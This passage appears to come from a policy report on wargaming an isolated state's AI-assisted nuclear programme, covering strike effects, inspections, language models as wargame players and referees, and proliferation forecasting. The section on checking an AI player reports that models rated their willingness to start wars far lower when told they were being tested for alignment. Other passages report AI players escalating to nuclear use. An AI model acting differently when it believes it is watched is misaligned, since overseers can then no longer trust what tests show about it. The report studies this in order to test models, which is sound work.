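A strike can also make leaders more determined to build a bomb. Just Security's *Israeli Strikes Risk Driving Iran Toward Nuclear Weapons* argues that Israel's attack made a nuclear-armed Iran more likely in the long run, partly because bombing cannot destroy the whole programme. Chatham House's *Israel's strikes might accelerate Iran's race towards nuclear weapons* (2025) expected many people in Tehran to call for a greater nuclear effort, because the attacks had exposed the weakness of Iran's conventional defences.

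Supporters of the strikes reply that intent matters less if a state lacks the means. They also think Iran now has more reason to hesitate. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, has argued that Iran would find it harder to protect its nuclear sites if it rushed for a weapon, because its air defences are damaged.

Earlier strikes provide evidence for both sides. According to 19FortyFive, Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor delayed the programme but led Saddam Hussein to put more effort into another route to a bomb. Israel's 2007 attack on a Syrian reactor succeeded, and no facilities for the next stages of making a weapon were found. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but Syria may have been easier to stop because it had less left to rebuild with.

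Neither side can yet prove its case about Iran. The US estimate of up to a year applies only if Iran decides to build a weapon, which it denies wanting. Iran had also moved closer to a weapon before the attacks, so any further movement would not necessarily result from them.

The two sides would have to agree on how a strike changes both the chance that leaders decide to build a bomb and the chance that they succeed. In an invented example, a state has a 20% chance of deciding to build a bomb and an 80% chance of succeeding within five years if it does, so the chance of a bomb is 16%. A strike lowers the chance of success to 50%. The strike reduces the overall risk of a bomb only if the chance that leaders decide to build stays below 32%, because 32% × 50% is also 16%. The ministry therefore cannot judge whether a strike would help from estimates of physical damage alone.

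### What the strikes did to inspections

The attacks also made Iran's programme harder to monitor. Iran declared the Isfahan plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day and prevented the visit. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters.

The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Tehran of "stonewalling", as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*. Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. The strikes interrupted the inspections, but Iran has since had well over a year to let inspectors back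 in.

Even if inspectors return, they may be unable to work out what happened while they were away. The Conversation explains that inspectors rely on an unbroken chain of records from seals, cameras and samples, and cannot simply resume it after a gap.

Sanctions had a similar side effect. After European governments triggered the return of UN sanctions in September 2025, Iran said it would suspend cooperation with the IAEA (Davenport, 2025, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). A year later the agency's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 to 3, with China, Russia and Niger against (Washington Examiner, *IAEA reports Iran nuclear program to UN Security Council*). The referral imposed no new sanctions, and bne IntelliNews notes that Russia or China could veto further measures.

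An action that delays a programme can therefore also make it harder to detect. Suppose a strike lengthens the invented programme from 48 months to 60, but the state responds by expelling inspectors, and the monthly chance of discovery falls from 3% to 2%. The chance that the programme stays hidden until it finishes then rises from 23% to 30%.

The ministry should continue its wargame for several turns after any strike, because the effects on intent and inspections take time to appear. The programme team should decide whether to rebuild before the referees tell it how much survived. If the team chooses to rebuild without knowing whether it can, the organisers learn something about its intent that a damage assessment would not show.

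## Using language models as players and analysts

The ministry's wargame now needs several foreign teams, a few turns after any strike and a second run without the advanced AI, which would take up the time of many scarce experts. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could play the same game overnight and then repeat it hundreds of times.

### Five jobs for a model

A model can take five roles in an exercise. It could play the isolated state and direct its programme, or play an opposing team, such as the worried neighbour, while people run the programme. It could referee by ruling on what each move achieves. It could also take notes or write variants of the scenario, such as 50 versions of the neighbour's government.

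The main attraction of AI players is that they make it easy to repeat a game many times. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, suggests that models could play thousands of games and "explore proliferation dynamics", among other subjects. He adds that researchers first have to establish where models reason like people and where they don't. An AI referee might apply the same standard to every move, and an AI note-taker would free the human note-takers to listen.

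Language models are safest for taking notes and writing scenario variants, because a person can check the notes against what participants remember and discard silly variants. The model should run on the ministry's own computers. Using it as a player or referee is riskier because its output becomes part of the result.

### How steady is an AI referee?

In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) had AI referees decide how difficult 378 player actions from nine games were. He kept the dice rolls the same, so an outcome could change only if a ruling did. Running the same model again changed 3% to 6% of the outcomes when the referee could adjust a figure from the rulebook, and 14% to 16% when it set the difficulty freely.

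Totals can hide changes in individual rulings. A panel of four AI referees reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes changed by only eight because 24 reversals in one direction were partly offset by 16 in the other. In the ministry's game, reversing a single ruling on whether a foreign agency finds a hidden plant could change the rest of the game. One published finding from the games Epstein studied depended on only 15 rulings. He recommends publishing the number of rulings behind each conclusion.

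He measured consistency, not accuracy. A referee that always rules that AI saves four months is perfectly consistent, even if AI actually saves no time. Having the referee follow a rulebook makes its rulings more consistent, but the result then depends more on whoever wrote the rulebook.

### Asking models whether to build a bomb

The most relevant test of AI players is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, by researchers at CSIS and Scale AI, a company that tests AI models. Two international relations experts wrote its 151 scenarios. In 25 of them a state decides whether to pursue nuclear weapons, and in 25 others it decides how strongly to act against another state's programme. The rest cover arms control and crises.

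The researchers put different countries into the scenarios, which gave 9,514 prompts. They asked eight models each prompt five times and collected about 380,000 answers. Four models were American (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick) and four were Chinese (DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3). Because there were no right answers to score against, the researchers calculated how often each model chose each option, weighting every scenario equally, and tested whether the differences between models could be due to chance.

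In one scenario about acquiring weapons, Japan faces several threatening neighbours, and powerful soldiers and scientists want a bomb. The model has to recommend whether to build one. Across all 25 scenarios, three models advised against building every time, and the other five did so at least 98.9% of the time. No two models differed significantly. The results did not differ significantly between countries either, although among the seven that the researchers list separately, Iran had the highest rate of advice to build, at 5%.

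If the ministry used these models to play national leaders, hardly any state in the game would start a nuclear weapons programme. Nine real states have nuclear weapons, so the models' advice is a poor guide to what governments do.

The design of the test may explain part of the result. The researchers asked the models to advise a government, not to predict what its leaders would do. There were only two options, so a model could not recommend hedging, which many real states have chosen. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models picked it in 14 of 48 answers about building a bomb or stopping another state from building one. Every prompt about building a bomb also included a comment from local officials, so the effect of these comments is unknown. In the Japanese example, some officials worry about violating the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Refusals to answer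 were too rare to matter.

The scenarios about stopping another state's programme are relevant to the ministry's foreign teams. Every model chose the middle level of intervention most often, and none chose the strongest more than about 9% of the time overall. Averaged across the models, the rate for the strongest option was 22% when the acting country was Israel, 9% when it was the United States and under 2% when it was Brazil. A model playing a fictional neighbour may therefore behave differently depending on which real country the briefing resembles. Anyone reusing these results should check the option labels first, because the researchers' published example swaps the texts of the mildest and strongest options.

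The models were most consistent on prompts about acquiring weapons, where their answers look least like the historical record. All five runs gave the same answer for 99% of those prompts, compared with 63% of prompts about stopping another state and 43% of prompts about crises.

### Why some AI players use nuclear weapons and others don't

Payne had three models lead two fictional nuclear powers through 21 crises, with 329 turns in total. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The models never chose any of the eight kinds of concession available to them, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

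Behaviour also depended heavily on the scenario. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, mostly because it held back. With a deadline, it escalated sharply and won six of eight. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not be the only cause.

The rules probably explain some of the escalation. The models chose from a 30-step list adapted from the "escalation ladder" of Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist. The side that chose the higher step generally gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game, so players had a good reason to escalate. Random accidents could also push a move higher than the model chose, and they caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars.

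League and Dawson (2026) describe a different result in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* Their AI players also led two nuclear-armed states, but wrote their own moves and set their own goals. The players avoided war, even after one side, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. League and Dawson then told Red to settle a border dispute on its own terms, and the players began using nuclear weapons.

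League and Dawson suspect that a game's objectives cause escalation. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) blame the models' training data, which they think contains far more about coercion and deterrence than about calming a crisis. Both explanations could be right, since a model might learn how to escalate from its training data but do so only when the game's objectives encourage it. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they acknowledge that they can't tell which difference from Payne's game mattered.

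The ministry's main question assumes that the isolated state's leaders have decided to build a bomb, so the ministry can tell an AI player this. But it can't give that instruction when studying whether leaders would make that decision, because the instruction would determine the answer.

Training data also affects how much the games can reveal about theories of strategy. The models in Payne's study reasoned much like Kahn and other well-known strategists, and he counts this as support for some of those strategists' ideas. But all three models had probably learned from the strategists' work, so the resemblance is weak evidence that real leaders think that way. Payne also argues, reasonably, that the Cold War setting did not dictate the results, because the three models behaved very differently in it. A model that explains why the isolated state wants a bomb may likewise be summarising what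 scholars have written about proliferation.

### An AI Russia against NATO officers

In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran a wargame to test an AI opponent (Wolfe 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). Fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries played five turns against ChatGPT 4.0, which took the role of Russia. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norway's economic zone in the Arctic. Afterwards, the attachés and four outside experts on Russia assessed how believable the AI had been.

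The experts found the model's moves coherent and often recognisably Russian. It invented a legal justification for the platform and combined diplomatic protests with deniable operations, which divided the allies over how to respond. But they thought it too logical and measured. It never made a nuclear threat or sent the kind of personal message between leaders that Russia has used in real crises. Wolfe thinks one reason is that its instructions included a penalty for escalation. It also made factual mistakes, such as offering Poland better terms for gas that Russia does not sell there.

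In one published game, the AI players nearly always used nuclear weapons, while in another, one AI player never threatened to. The games used different models, rules and crises, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered, but it does show that organisers could easily get the result they expected.

The AI's most worrying weakness for modelling a weapons programme is that it portrayed Russia as working too smoothly. Real Russian operations suffer from bottlenecks, corruption and bad news that never reaches the top, and the AI modelled almost none of this. A model running the isolated state's programme might also assume that everyone carries out orders on time, so the programme would finish too early. The game might also exaggerate the benefit of faster research, because the programme would lose less time to other delays. Organisers can reduce this problem by having the referee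 impose delays, as they would in a simulation.

This was a single game with an already dated model. The experts could judge only whether the AI seemed plausible, since nobody knows what Russia would have done.

### A thousand runs are not a thousand opinions

In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article published by the London defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay argues for running a model hundreds of times under varying conditions to explore how a crisis might unfold, not to predict it. In his simulations, states tended to use nuclear weapons first when they were about to lose a war in one region, not when the state itself was collapsing. He reached similar conclusions from tabletop exercises with people, but the material he gave the model included lessons from wargames, which may explain some of the agreement.

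Running more games gives a more precise measure of what a model tends to do, but does not show whether a real government would do the same. If a model makes the neighbour attack in 30% of 1,000 games, the ministry knows the model's rate to within about three percentage points. If a real government would attack 10% of the time, the model's rate is about 20 points too high, and running more games would not correct it.

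A standard formula from statistics shows how quickly shared mistakes reduce the value of extra opinions. If *n* judgements are equally reliable and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about as much as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judgements. With no correlation, 1,000 runs count as 1,000. With a correlation of 0.5, they count as about two. Nobody has measured the correlation for questions about proliferation, but runs of one model share all the same training, so it is probably high.

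Adding other models helps, though perhaps not much. The eight models in the benchmark came from eight companies in two countries and still gave almost identical advice about building a bomb. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the same briefings and choices as students in four simulations at American universities. Agreement among the models was 0.41, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Including the students lowered the score to 0.39, a difference too small to show much by itself.

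The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so random guessing would have matched the students 17% to 33% of the time. By the second round, the models did little or no better than that. This is discouraging for a proliferation game, which needs many more rounds.

Models can also misjudge human opponents in much simpler games. *Not Yet* (2026) reports a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide limited resources among several contests. People did better than the language models, whose strategies were plausible but less well suited to their opponents' play.

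### Human players are stand-ins too

Human players, such as a retired official playing the isolated state's president, also differ from the leaders they represent. League and Dawson point out that players bring biases from their own careers, behave differently from day to day, and tend to act when a real government would wait. Organisers rarely have enough players to measure these effects. The students in the comparison above were not national leaders, so a model whose choices differed from theirs was not necessarily wrong.

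This is a good argument against treating games with human players as the truth, but a weaker one for replacing the people. A diplomat, an engineer and a historian are likely to make different mistakes and can correct one another. They may also know things that never reached a model's training data, such as how staff on a delayed project hide its problems from the minister. The ministry can ask them afterwards what the game left out.

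Organisers can restart a model from exactly the same position and change one fact, whereas human players would remember the first game. The ministry could therefore use models to look for facts that seem to matter, then have its experts concentrate on those.

### Checking an AI player

Before relying on an AI player, the ministry should test it with differently worded instructions. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026), 20 models rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Adding one sentence saying they were being tested for alignment with human values lowered their average rating from about 21 to 7. The chance of success had been the most important factor for 17 models, but with the added sentence, civilian casualties were the most important for 12.

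The ministry should try versions with and without an explicit objective, a deadline and a list of options. It should also shuffle any list, change the fictional countries' names and leave out any mention of a test. Each version needs many runs.

Take the earlier idea of giving the neighbour either an accurate or an exaggerated report of the isolated state's AI. Two models might produce these invented results, which show how often the neighbour attacks:

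| Model | Neighbour's instructions | Accurate report | Exaggerated report | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Set your own goals | 10% | 25% | 15 points |
| A | Stop the programme | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
| B | Set your own goals | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| B | Stop the programme | 55% | 85% | 30 points |

The ministry could not say how likely an attack is, because the figures range from 10% to 85%. But exaggeration made an attack more likely in three of the four comparisons and less likely in none, so the idea is worth testing on people. The size of the effect is uncertain. Chupilkin's result is a reason for caution, because if wording changes which facts matter to a model, it can change the differences as well as the overall level.

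The second check is to use several models from different developers and report each one's results separately, since an average would hide a disagreement like the one between A and B. At least one model should be downloadable, because a company can change a hosted model between runs without telling anyone.

Next, the ministry should compare the models with people who have the same briefing and the same choices. After the first turn, it should put each model in the position the human players reached. Otherwise the model and the players will soon face different situations, and their choices will no longer be comparable. The organisers should decide beforehand how much disagreement would make them stop using the model for that role.

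The last check is to try the model on past cases, which is difficult because its training data probably include the outcomes. For the earlier case of South Korea and the French plant, the organisers could change the names, dates and other recognisable details, turn off the model's internet access, and ask what the government would do. They should then ask the model which real case this resembles, and discard its prediction if it names South Korea. Even if it doesn't name the country, it may still have recognised the case.

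They can also change an important fact, such as by writing a second version in which the protecting ally doesn't object to the purchase. If the model still predicts that the government will back down, it may be recalling the history, or it may predict restraint whatever the facts. The benchmark's experts removed the details of particular historical cases from their scenarios but then added the names of real countries, which could still lead a model to recall the history.

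The test cases should include states that built a bomb as well as states that stopped. If nine of 30 cases ended in a bomb, a model that always predicted restraint would be right 70% of the time, regardless of the details of each case. Scoring the two groups separately would reveal the problem, because the model would get all 21 cases of restraint right and the other nine wrong.

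## How far the results can serve as forecasts

The exercise supports neither a forecast that the next secret programme will go unnoticed nor one that AI will speed it up by half a year. But a busy minister will probably read both forecasts into the ministry's report if it says, "In four games, no foreign agency discovered the programme, and our experts expect the advanced AI to bring the first bomb forward by six months."

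### Why an exercise is not a prediction

The organisers chose to start with a state that had already decided to build a bomb, because they wanted to study what would happen next. They also wrote the description of the state's AI. The games therefore can't show how likely that starting point is, or how a state with different leaders would behave.

The players are also not the people who would make the real decisions. Rautenbach notes that some scholars consider behaviour in wargames closer to real behaviour than survey answers are, because choices in a game have consequences. That is a good reason to prefer games to surveys, but the consequences end with the game. A retired ambassador who orders an attack on a fictional plant won't face retaliation or voters. The people running the game add their own bias. In the worst case, according to Lawfare, they could steer it towards a result that the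 sponsor wants in order to justify a particular programme.

Nobody can check the main result against events either, because events would show only how long the programme took with advanced AI. If the isolated state got its bomb after 78 months, the ministry still would not know whether the programme would have taken 84 months without advanced AI.

Chester Nimitz's praise of wargaming, often cited by people who trust wargames as forecasts, is weak evidence that games can predict events. Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, later said that wargaming had anticipated nearly every aspect of the war with Japan, according to ARI's *Midway to Milliseconds* (2026), a paper from an American AI policy group. But US officers had gamed that war for some twenty years, changing the rules, scenarios and players as they went, so almost any event would have resembled something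 in one of the games. Nimitz also left out whatever the games anticipated that never happened.

### What exercises are for

Most professional wargamers would say that their exercises are not meant to predict what will happen. Exercises expose assumptions and turn up possibilities that nobody had considered. They also let researchers study rare events for which there is little other evidence (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022, *Wargaming for International Relations Research*).

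The Pacific games are a better example of this than of prediction. ARI credits them with helping the US Navy avoid the "through ticket", an unworkable plan for a rapid advance straight across the ocean. Showing that this plan would fail was useful whether or not the games forecast the war. Similarly, when the ministry's second programme team moved staff to the late project without the advanced AI, the move exposed a mistaken assumption about how much of the saving came from AI. That finding is useful even if no real state ever faces the same delay.

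The reply that these games are not meant as forecasts fails once a report attaches probabilities or dates to what happened in one. "The exercise suggests a 30% chance of a bomb by 2032" is a forecast even with a disclaimer, and readers will repeat the number without the disclaimer. The reply can also fail when players discover an "overlooked path", since they may have invented one that doesn't exist. A subject expert has to check it afterwards.

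Ministers need some probabilities. Deciding to pay for more inspectors, for example, implies some view of how likely a secret programme is. The ministry should therefore ask experts separately for probabilities and their reasons, rather than leave readers to infer probabilities from the games' outcomes.

### Four games in which nothing happened

If the games are independent and each has a chance *p* of ending in discovery, the chance of four games without a discovery is (1 − *p*)⁴. At the usual 95% confidence level, statisticians rule out only values of *p* that would produce this result less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)⁴ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.53. Foreign agencies might therefore find the programme in as many as about 53% of such games, even though the ministry saw four without a discovery.

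| Independent games without a discovery | Highest true frequency not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

By the same calculation, if the state got a bomb in all four games, the true success rate could still be as low as 47%.

These figures are too low, because the ministry's games were not independent. They shared a scenario, a briefing and a chief referee. If that referee believes that inspectors never find hidden plants, there will be no discoveries however many games the ministry runs. If the shared features made the four games only as informative as two independent ones, the limit would rise from 53% to 78%.

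As with repeated runs of a language model, even 59 independent games would only establish how often something happens in the game.

### Sixty years of proliferation forecasts

Forecasters have predicted the spread of nuclear weapons since the 1940s, mostly without games. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that there could be 15 to 25 new nuclear states by the 1970s (Yusuf 2009, *Predicting Proliferation*). Four states had nuclear weapons at the time. Six more have built them in the 63 years since, and one of those, South Africa, has given them up.

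A month before Kennedy's warning, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told him privately that at least eight more states might have the bomb within a decade. He named China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Ten years later China had the bomb, and most historians think Israel did too. India and South Africa built theirs later, and the other four never built one. This fits Yusuf's general finding that forecasters had listed every state that went on to build nuclear weapons, but got the dates wrong and expected far too many other states to build them.

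Forecasters also overreacted to single events. In 1962 the British writers Leonard Beaton and John Maddox expected capable states such as India and Sweden to keep abstaining from nuclear weapons. Then China tested a bomb, and by 1966 Beaton thought there could be 32 nuclear states by 1995. Predictions of chain reactions, in which one new nuclear state prompts its neighbours to follow, have remained popular. *Predicting Proliferation* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) describes the actual spread as "both limited and slow", though its author admits to having sometimes made such predictions.

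Other forecasts were wrong in the opposite direction. Five days before the first Soviet test in August 1949, American intelligence still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Leslie Groves, who had run the US bomb project, had predicted it would take 20 years, and President Harry Truman had thought the Soviet Union would never build a bomb, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*.

The Chinese case is closer to what the ministry is asking its experts about AI, because US analysts had to judge how much outside help would speed up a weapons programme. In 1960, when China was receiving Soviet help, they thought it could test a device between 1962 and 1964. In 1962, after the help had slowed, they thought the test might not come until several years after 1963. China tested in 1964, within the original range. The device used highly enriched uranium, which the CIA had not expected to be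 ready before 1966. The analysts apparently overestimated how much difference the help made.

Yusuf attributes much of the pessimism in early forecasts to a belief that technology drives proliferation. Forecasters looked at which states could build a bomb and paid too little attention to whether they wanted to. An exercise that assumes a state has already decided to build a bomb can lead its readers to make the same mistake.

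Kennedy's warning may also have helped to prevent what it described, since governments agreed the Non-Proliferation Treaty five years later. If so, the forecast was wrong partly because governments acted on it, which makes it hard to score fairly.

### Do intelligence agencies exaggerate?

Several researchers have scored intelligence estimates systematically, and their results seem to conflict. In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2021) examined close to 200 US assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions, made between 1957 and 1966, and found that almost 80% were right. Accuracy improved sharply over the period. According to his *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*, of the judgements he coded as certain, six of the 14 made in 1957 and 1958 were right, compared with 29 of the 31 made between 1960 and 1966. The early mistakes were mostly false alarms about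 countries such as Belgium, Canada and Italy.

Montgomery, the sceptic about emerging technologies, compared US estimates for 16 countries thought to have pursued nuclear weapons. Koch's 2010 profile of him, *Weapons grade*, reports that the United States had overestimated nine of them and that its estimates tended to follow existing policy. *Misunderestimation*, an earlier conference paper from this research (2006), describes an uneven record, with both overestimates and underestimates. Montgomery and Adam Mount published a later version in 2014 as *Misestimation*.

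Later evidence can change a score, as one of the nine shows. In 2010, Montgomery considered US warnings about a North Korean uranium enrichment programme dubious. That November, North Korea showed visiting American experts an enrichment plant, which makes the warnings look more credible than they did when he graded them.

Alex Bollfrass reached a nearly opposite conclusion from the archives. He writes in Good Authority that American and British estimates were right well over 90% of the time, and that underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s.

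These researchers were probably counting different things. Miller scored judgements about intentions, while Montgomery asked whether the United States had judged each country's capabilities correctly. Bollfrass's percentages cover many separate assessments, including routine ones that were correct. If analysts assessed a country correctly nine times and wrongly once, one researcher could record a failure and another a 90% success rate.

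Even a single estimate can be hard to score. In 1969 British intelligence predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years, according to *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*. India set off its first nuclear explosion five years and four months later, so the prediction was literally correct but would have falsely reassured a minister. The same article found that agencies did not habitually exaggerate unless they expected an arms race, so exaggeration may be a greater risk in exercises whose scenario includes a nervous neighbouring state.

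Statistical studies of proliferation have similar problems. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, warn that the start and end dates of nuclear programmes are ambiguous, and that researchers rarely check whether their findings hold with different dates. India's programme could have finished in 1974, around 1990 or in 1998, depending on the definition. They also think studies overlook motives such as prestige and bureaucratic power, and they caution against applying statistical results to policy too hastily.

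The ministry therefore can't correct its own estimate by a standard amount. Adjusting for alarmism would have improved the estimate for Sweden but made the error about the Soviet Union worse.

### Too few successes for a base rate

Forecasters often start with a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases. Ten states have built nuclear weapons. That is about 5% of the world's states, very roughly a third of those that have explored the option, and a larger share of those that made a serious attempt. Each of these could be the right base rate for some question, so the organisers have to justify their choice.

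Limiting the comparison to more similar cases leaves fewer of them. The isolated state is poor, under sanctions and partway through a programme, like North Korea and perhaps two or three others. If one of three such states succeeded, the base rate is 33%, but it rises to 50% if the organisers decide that one of the failures wasn't comparable.

The older cases may also be poor guides. Six of the ten states probably had their weapons before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and so faced fewer inspections and obstacles. None of the ten had modern AI, so their histories can help the ministry estimate how long a programme takes without AI, but not how much time AI saves.

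### Most forecasters expected too little from AI

AI forecasters have recently tended to underestimate progress, the opposite of the mistake most nuclear forecasters made. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. He found that superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions) and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

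Todd expected faster AI progress than most people did, yet he predicted that AI would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It scored 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054, but AI appears to have done so in September 2026.

But *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked its numerical predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress had been about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. They could make this comparison only because the scenario contained specific, dated claims.

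The forecasters who underestimated AI's test scores were mostly right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. An expert could likewise badly underestimate the next model and still be roughly right about when a state would build a bomb. The forecasters' record is a good reason to include a very capable AI in the scenarios, but a much weaker reason to expect that AI would save a state much time.

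### Why the errors don't cancel out

Past forecasters expected states to build bombs sooner than they did and AI to improve more slowly than it did. These errors would cancel out only if they were the same size, and nobody knows how large either will be in future forecasts.

Suppose the isolated state would take 48, 84 or 120 months without the advanced AI, and the AI would cut that time by 0%, 25% or 50%. The table gives the total time in months for each combination.

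| Without advanced AI | AI saves nothing | AI saves a quarter | AI saves half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 months | 48 | 36 | 24 |
| 84 months | 84 | 63 | 42 |
| 120 months | 120 | 90 | 60 |

If the ministry knew that the programme would take 84 months without AI, its forecast with AI would range from 42 to 84 months. If it knew only that AI would cut the time by a quarter, the forecast would range from 36 to 90 months. Because it knows neither, the forecast ranges from 24 to 120 months, and AI could save between zero and five years.

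If the errors are independent, the two extremes are less likely than the middle, but the errors may be correlated. An expert who thinks of a bomb as mainly a technical problem will tend to expect both a short baseline and a large effect from AI. If she is wrong to think of it that way, both errors will make her predicted date too early.

Experts' ranges are also likely to be too narrow. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 judgements by nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time. Nearly all the officials (96%) would have scored better if they had been less certain throughout. These were quick answers to surveys, so careful analysis may do better. Two minutes of training significantly reduced the overconfidence.

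### Vivid scenarios can crowd out likelier ones

If a forecast gives a wide range that includes a bomb in two years, readers will focus on the two years. In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) argue that alarming possibilities already get this kind of attention in discussions of chemical and biological weapons. Officials and commentators discuss hypothetical AI-designed germs while Russia is using a chemical weapon in Ukraine. The US government has closed or shrunk many of the offices whose specialists could have judged which scenarios were realistic.

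According to Arnold and Mauroni, the Pentagon's budget for chemical and biological defence has been mostly flat for 20 years, so new scares tend to spread the same money over more threats. They want governments to pay attention to new technology, but to test the assumptions behind a scenario before basing a strategy on it.

Detail makes a scenario more convincing, but each added condition makes it less likely. Suppose the ministry's story requires a decision to build a bomb, a powerful downloadable model, good data, a hidden plant and inattentive neighbours. If each has a 70% chance and they are independent, the chance of all five is about 17%. The officials in the NATO study were especially prone to believing false statements, and the study recommends always considering more than one hypothesis. The ministry could give equal space to less dramatic scenarios, such as a state that uses hardly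 any AI and relies on a plant that inspectors can no longer visit.

There are no known cases of a state using modern AI to build its first bomb, so Arnold and Mauroni's advice to rely more on data from real incidents is of limited use here. A government that waited for such a case would be too late to prevent it. The record of AI forecasts also suggests that people who dismissed surprising scenarios were often wrong. The better safeguard is to make the scenario's claims specific enough for events to contradict them.

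### Making the results checkable

The ministry can't wait decades to see whether the isolated state gets a bomb, but it can test some of the beliefs behind its estimate much sooner. It needs dated indicators, which are public events that will clearly have happened or not by a fixed day. Before the report comes out, each expert gives a probability for each one. Suppose the historian and the AI researcher from the earlier panel answer three questions, and the ministry checks the results at the end of 2028:

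| By 31 December 2028 | Historian | AI researcher | What happened (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working engineers rate a downloadable model as useful as a specialist colleague | 30% | 90% | Yes |
| A published study finds that AI shortens the building of large industrial plants by at least 20% | 5% | 60% | No |
| The IAEA reports that AI helped it find an undeclared site | 20% | 20% | No |

The standard way to score such answers is the Brier score, which is the average across questions of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). A lower score is better. The AI researcher's score is (0.1² + 0.6² + 0.2²) / 3, or about 0.14. The historian's is (0.7² + 0.05² + 0.2²) / 3, or about 0.18.

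Answering 50% every time would give a Brier score of 0.25. Somebody who answered 100%, 100% and 0% would do worse, scoring 0.33 despite being right about two of the three, because the Brier score penalises confident mistakes heavily.

The researcher has the better score, but three questions are far too few to show that she is the better forecaster. She was also wrong about industrial plants, which matter most to a programme waiting for material. The best indicators are the ones on which the experts disagree most. If the ministry had thought her view and the historian's equally likely to be right, the "no" on the question about industrial plants should lower the probability it gives her view from 50% to about 30%, while a "yes" would have raised it to about 92%.

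The Brier score can reveal real differences in forecast accuracy. In Miller's data, for countries that US intelligence had identified as targets, the estimates of 1957 and 1958 scored 0.520, worse than the 0.243 an analyst would have scored by using the base rate every time. The estimates from 1960 to 1966 scored 0.065, better than the base rate's 0.230.

A forecast can be scored only if it makes a clear claim. Miller had to leave out about a fifth of the assessments he found because they used words like "could" or "might". Friedman (2014) observed that US intelligence agencies had never systematically measured the accuracy of their estimates, although they investigated notable failures.

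AI systems can now provide cheap second opinions on such indicators. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that these systems equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. He lists conditional questions, about how one event would change the chance of another, among the remaining challenges. The ministry's main question is conditional, so the ministry should use AI forecasts for the indicators before relying on them to estimate how many months AI would save.

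The ministry should also repeat the exercise every year or two with the same fictional state and the same questions, updating only the description of the AI. If half the experts return and half are new, the ministry can tell whether a change in the estimate comes from better AI or from different people. It should publish the full rules and briefings so that another institute can run the exercise with its own referees. ARI describes the Pentagon's central archive of wargames as full of half-documented exercises, which nobody could repeat properly.

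Reviewing old estimates seems to have helped the American analysts of the 1950s. Miller's *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) cites a 1960 CIA study of how accurate the agency's 1958 proliferation estimate had been. The share of correct judgements rose from 39% in 1957 to 56% in 1958 and 92% in 1960. Miller considered other explanations, including staff turnover and the first spy satellites, and concluded that the analysts had learned from their mistakes.
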